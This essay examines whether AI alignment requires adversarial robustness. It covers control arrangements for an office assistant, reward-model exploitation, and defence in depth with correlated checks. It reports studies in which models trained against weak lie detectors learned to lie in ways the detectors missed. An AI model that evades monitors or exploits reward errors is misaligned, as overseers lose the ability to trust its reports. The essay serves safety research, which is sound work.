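Suppose the firm lets its AI office assistant prepare payments but not send them. A separate program sends the money, and only to accounts on a list the assistant can't edit. A forger who fools the assistant might make the firm pay a genuine supplier twice, but won't receive the money. FAR.AI accepts that this approach still needs some trusted core. Here the core is the list and the program that checks it. Both are much easier to secure than a language model, although the forger may now try to deceive whoever adds suppliers to the list. If "aligned" means behaving as intended, the logical reading of the priority claim is false of the assistant, though it may still be true of the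 whole arrangement.

Helper models need similar limits. When developers use a helper only to inspect the main model, FAR.AI recommends that the main model have no way to query it and that nobody train on its results. The second recommendation is harder to follow than it sounds, because a company that has spent heavily on a model will probably respond to a failed audit by adjusting the training and trying again. Suppose the model has a fault that no adjustment removes, and each audit has a 10% chance of missing it. If the audits are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions will pass, and the company will release that version with the fault still in it.

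Developers can't isolate a reward model, so they have to limit how strongly training optimizes against it. They can start with a model that imitates people and choose how much reward training to add. After people correct the reward model, developers can also roll the main model back to an earlier saved version and retrain it. The reward model then only has to avoid rewarding the same trick twice. Otherwise it would have to avoid rewarding any trick even once, because the main model keeps what it learns from a trick that works. Comparing the two versions of the main model may also reveal a trick that nobody had noticed.

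In the discussion of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Gleave suggested repeating each stage until people approve of the result. He expected this to need many more human ratings than ordinary training, and thought the difference would be a good measure of how much of a handicap fragile reward models are. Restarting brought only limited gains in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, which suggests that the handicap is real. Rollback also depends on people recognising the trick.

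### How good a helper has to be

FAR.AI has since tested what happens when a model is trained against a fragile helper. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations, and used it to help label about 65,000 pairs of one honest and one deceptive answer. If the detector flagged an answer, a simulated expert judged it. Otherwise, the answer went to a cheaper simulated rater that preferred undetected lies to honest answers. An undetected lie earned 2 points, an honest answer 1, and a detected lie −1.

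If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which is less than an honest answer earns whenever t is above one third. A model that lied indiscriminately would therefore do badly even against a mediocre detector. But when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers, and nearly all of these lies got past the detector. Training had found the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

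The same training produced mostly honest models when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to an honest starting point. Direct preference optimisation kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors. It uses a fixed set of answers, so the model can't try out new lies during training. Cundy and Gleave also recommend holding back a separate monitor to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

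*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with larger models, used a detector that caught 99% of lies. Undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% of those from one with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still too high to trust the model. The detector also did worse on material unlike its training data. In one such test, it flagged more than half of a smaller model's honest answers.

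Clever wording can fool these detectors, so they lack good worst-case robustness, yet some of them helped produce honest models. This supports a moderate version of the operational reading, in which a helper has to be accurate on the material it will judge, and more accurate the harder training optimizes against it.

### The arithmetic of combined checks

FAR.AI also recommends combining helpers of different kinds, such as tests that try to provoke bad behaviour and tools that inspect a model's internal workings. Developers can then tolerate some checks failing as long as another detects the problem. Engineers call this defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both endorsed it.

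Suppose three checks each miss 10% of failures. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of failures. Now suppose a shared weakness defeats all three together 5% of the time, while each still misses 10% overall. In the other 95% of cases, each check must miss about 5.3%. If those remaining misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

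Each check is as accurate as before, but together they let through 50 times as many failures. Adding more checks with the same weakness will never bring the share of failures they miss below 5%, and an attacker who finds the weakness can push that share much higher.

With two checks, the effect depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of failures and the correlation is ρ, both will miss

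p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of language models judging whether statements are true. Pairing models from different families, in the hope that they would make different mistakes, lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 with one way of reading the models' activations. For two checks that each miss 10%, this would reduce joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%, compared with 1% for independent checks. Halving each check's error rate while leaving ρ at 0.36 would reduce them further, to 2.0%. In the actual tests, pairs from different families both accepted a false statement 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the activations, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

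How developers combine the verdicts also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote discards a lone correct answer, whereas under FAR.AI's proposal, a lone objection would count as a warning. This would produce more false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases, together they will wrongly flag about 14%.

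There are reasons to expect models to share weaknesses. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* points out that few collections of text are as large as the internet, so models trained on these collections plausibly rely on the same misleading patterns. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among those from the same developer, so models with independent errors may become harder to find as models improve. Attacks can also transfer from one system to another. Without adjustment, FAR.AI's attack on KataGo won about 3% of games against two other Go programs, a low rate but better than human professionals manage. A single input can also combine tricks aimed at several checks.

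Developers can try to choose models whose mistakes differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models composed their answers to open-ended questions. When they used these differences to choose groups of five models, the groups' majority votes were wrong about a tenth less often than those of equally capable groups. This improvement is useful, but the models' mistakes are still far from independent.

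Using different methods may help more than using different models. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques on seven conditions that might make them fail. Reinforcement learning from human feedback shared almost all its weaknesses with the two other techniques that take few resources to adopt. Two techniques seemed to complement each other better: debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they did not include falsified inputs among the seven conditions.

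That omission matters because a false picture of the situation is an obvious weakness for different checks to share. An automated auditor, a human reviewer and a reward model will all miss a failure if the log they read leaves it out. This seems to be the best reply that people who put robustness first have to the argument for fault tolerance. But developers can address the problem without making any of the models harder to fool, by giving one check a separate source of information, such as the bank's own record of payments.

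### Choosing the setting

A system may need less robustness if nobody hostile can reach it. A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be* adversarially robust?, observes that ChatGPT's safeguards must withstand attack because some of its users try to break them. The post questions what would put similar pressure on a system without such users. FAR.AI agrees that developers can protect a vulnerable system from outsiders by keeping it off the internet or restricting who can use it. One reader of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* noted that its definition of solved robustness does not clearly distinguish a system that nobody *can* exploit from one that nobody *will*. If outsiders cannot reach a system, it may be enough that nobody will exploit it.

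Several people replied to the LessWrong post that pressure can come from inside the system, since an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan will tend to exploit errors in the scoring. Others answered that an agent needn't plan like this. People, for example, know their judgement is fallible, and they can avoid situations likely to distort it instead of looking for whatever would impress them most. Both sides could accept that a model that only imitates people, without searching for high scores, needs less robustness when its inputs are trustworthy.

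Sealing a useful agent off from untrusted material is difficult in practice because it has to read some of it, such as invoices from outside the firm. A system can also be misled by its setting without an attacker, as happened in the misconfigured hacking tests of 2026. The seal itself has to be robust too, and somebody has to check that it works.

Even a public service can rely partly on safeguards outside the model. A commenter on *Adversarial robustness could help prevent catastrophic misuse* argued that companies could limit the worst misuse of models they sell online without making them more robust than GPT-4 was. For example, a company can verify customers' identities and close suspicious accounts, neither of which requires the model to resist every attempt at misuse.

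On the logical reading, a fragile system in a sealed setting can count as aligned if the definition covers only the inputs the system will receive. On the operational reading, people may trust results from that setting but shouldn't assume they hold elsewhere. This seriously limits deployment but limits research much less, because researchers can often choose the inputs.

### When weaknesses help the testers

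Robustness could make it harder to uncover harmful behavior in a misaligned system. A commenter on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argued that testers could use such a system's weaknesses to get it to reveal harmful actions it was hiding. The commenter suggested that developers might ideally leave a few secret weaknesses in place, but still guessed that solving robustness would do more good than harm.

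Gleave agreed that weaknesses in the main model could be useful, though developers would not usually want them in the helpers. Outsiders could exploit these weaknesses too, but he thought this might be acceptable for an isolated system whose job was to help build a more robust and better-aligned successor. He doubted that the advantage would last, because if robustness is achievable, very advanced systems will probably improve themselves until they have it. The tests could give an early warning, but there may be only a short period when a system is dangerous enough to need them and still weak enough for them to work.

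The tests would also be better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If a system reveals a break-in and other records confirm it, the testers have found a real problem. If it reveals nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the test may have failed to uncover it.

This objection doesn't affect the logical reading, since it concerns systems that are already misaligned. For this one method, it reverses the operational reading, because the test works only if the system is not robust against the tester. It also counts against making every component robust as early as possible, since developers might reasonably want robust helpers well before they want a robust main model.

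### The order of research

Even if every alignment method eventually needs some robustness, researchers can work on those methods before robustness is solved. *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a post from the London AI company Conjecture, makes a similar point about interpretability, though it uses "robustness" differently, to mean that a plan still works when people carry it out imperfectly. Some researchers had argued that alignment reduces to interpretability, because people who could see everything an AI system was thinking would catch every problem in time. The post accepts this for the sake of argument, but argues that it requires complete or nearly complete interpretability. If the tools are merely good, the argument fails, so researchers should pursue other work in parallel.

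The post adds that this is an objection to relying on interpretability alone, not to researching it. In a reply to a reader of *Robustness to Scaling Down*, its author suggested that imperfect tools might be enough when combined with a precise account of problem behaviours such as deception. The argument about deceived perception also counts only against relying on interpretability alone, so it gives researchers no reason to stop work.

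A plan to solve robustness first does badly on Conjecture's test. If researchers solve robustness completely and in time, they can then apply other methods to reliable systems, but partial success would leave them with fairly robust systems and little work on anything else. FAR.AI thought researchers were unlikely to meet even its low bar for robustness before transformative AI, so a plan that depends on meeting it looks risky.

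*The Hammer and the Nuke* gives other reasons to prioritise robustness, including that researchers can run concrete tests now and learn to expect attack. A claim that a defence works can be refuted more quickly and clearly than most theories about future AI systems. Nicholas Carlini, who is known for breaking published defences, gives an example in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A leading security conference had published a defence for an image classifier that was 92% accurate on ordinary images. Carlini changed one character in the attack used to test it, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

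But the example also shows that clear tests do not guarantee progress. Carlini says researchers know more about evaluating the robustness of image classifiers than about anything else in the field, yet they still published a defence that failed at once. Researchers can also test their methods as an attacker would without studying robustness itself. Cundy and Gleave, for example, trained models against their own lie detector to see whether the models would learn to evade it.

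Putting robustness first could also mean building much more powerful systems before learning how to align them, because the easiest way to make a model more robust may be to make it more capable. In the 2024 talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave reported that one attack's success rate fell from about 90% to 10% as models grew roughly a thousandfold. To avoid this danger, FAR.AI recommends narrowing the gap between a model's average and worst performance, instead of just raising the worst.

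The view that robustness must come first is more convincing for particular decisions than for research as a whole, because checking after some decisions may be too late. Developers should find out how many lies a detector misses before they train a model against it, because training against a weak detector can teach the model to lie without getting caught. They should also confirm that a test environment is closed before they let an agent attack anything inside it.
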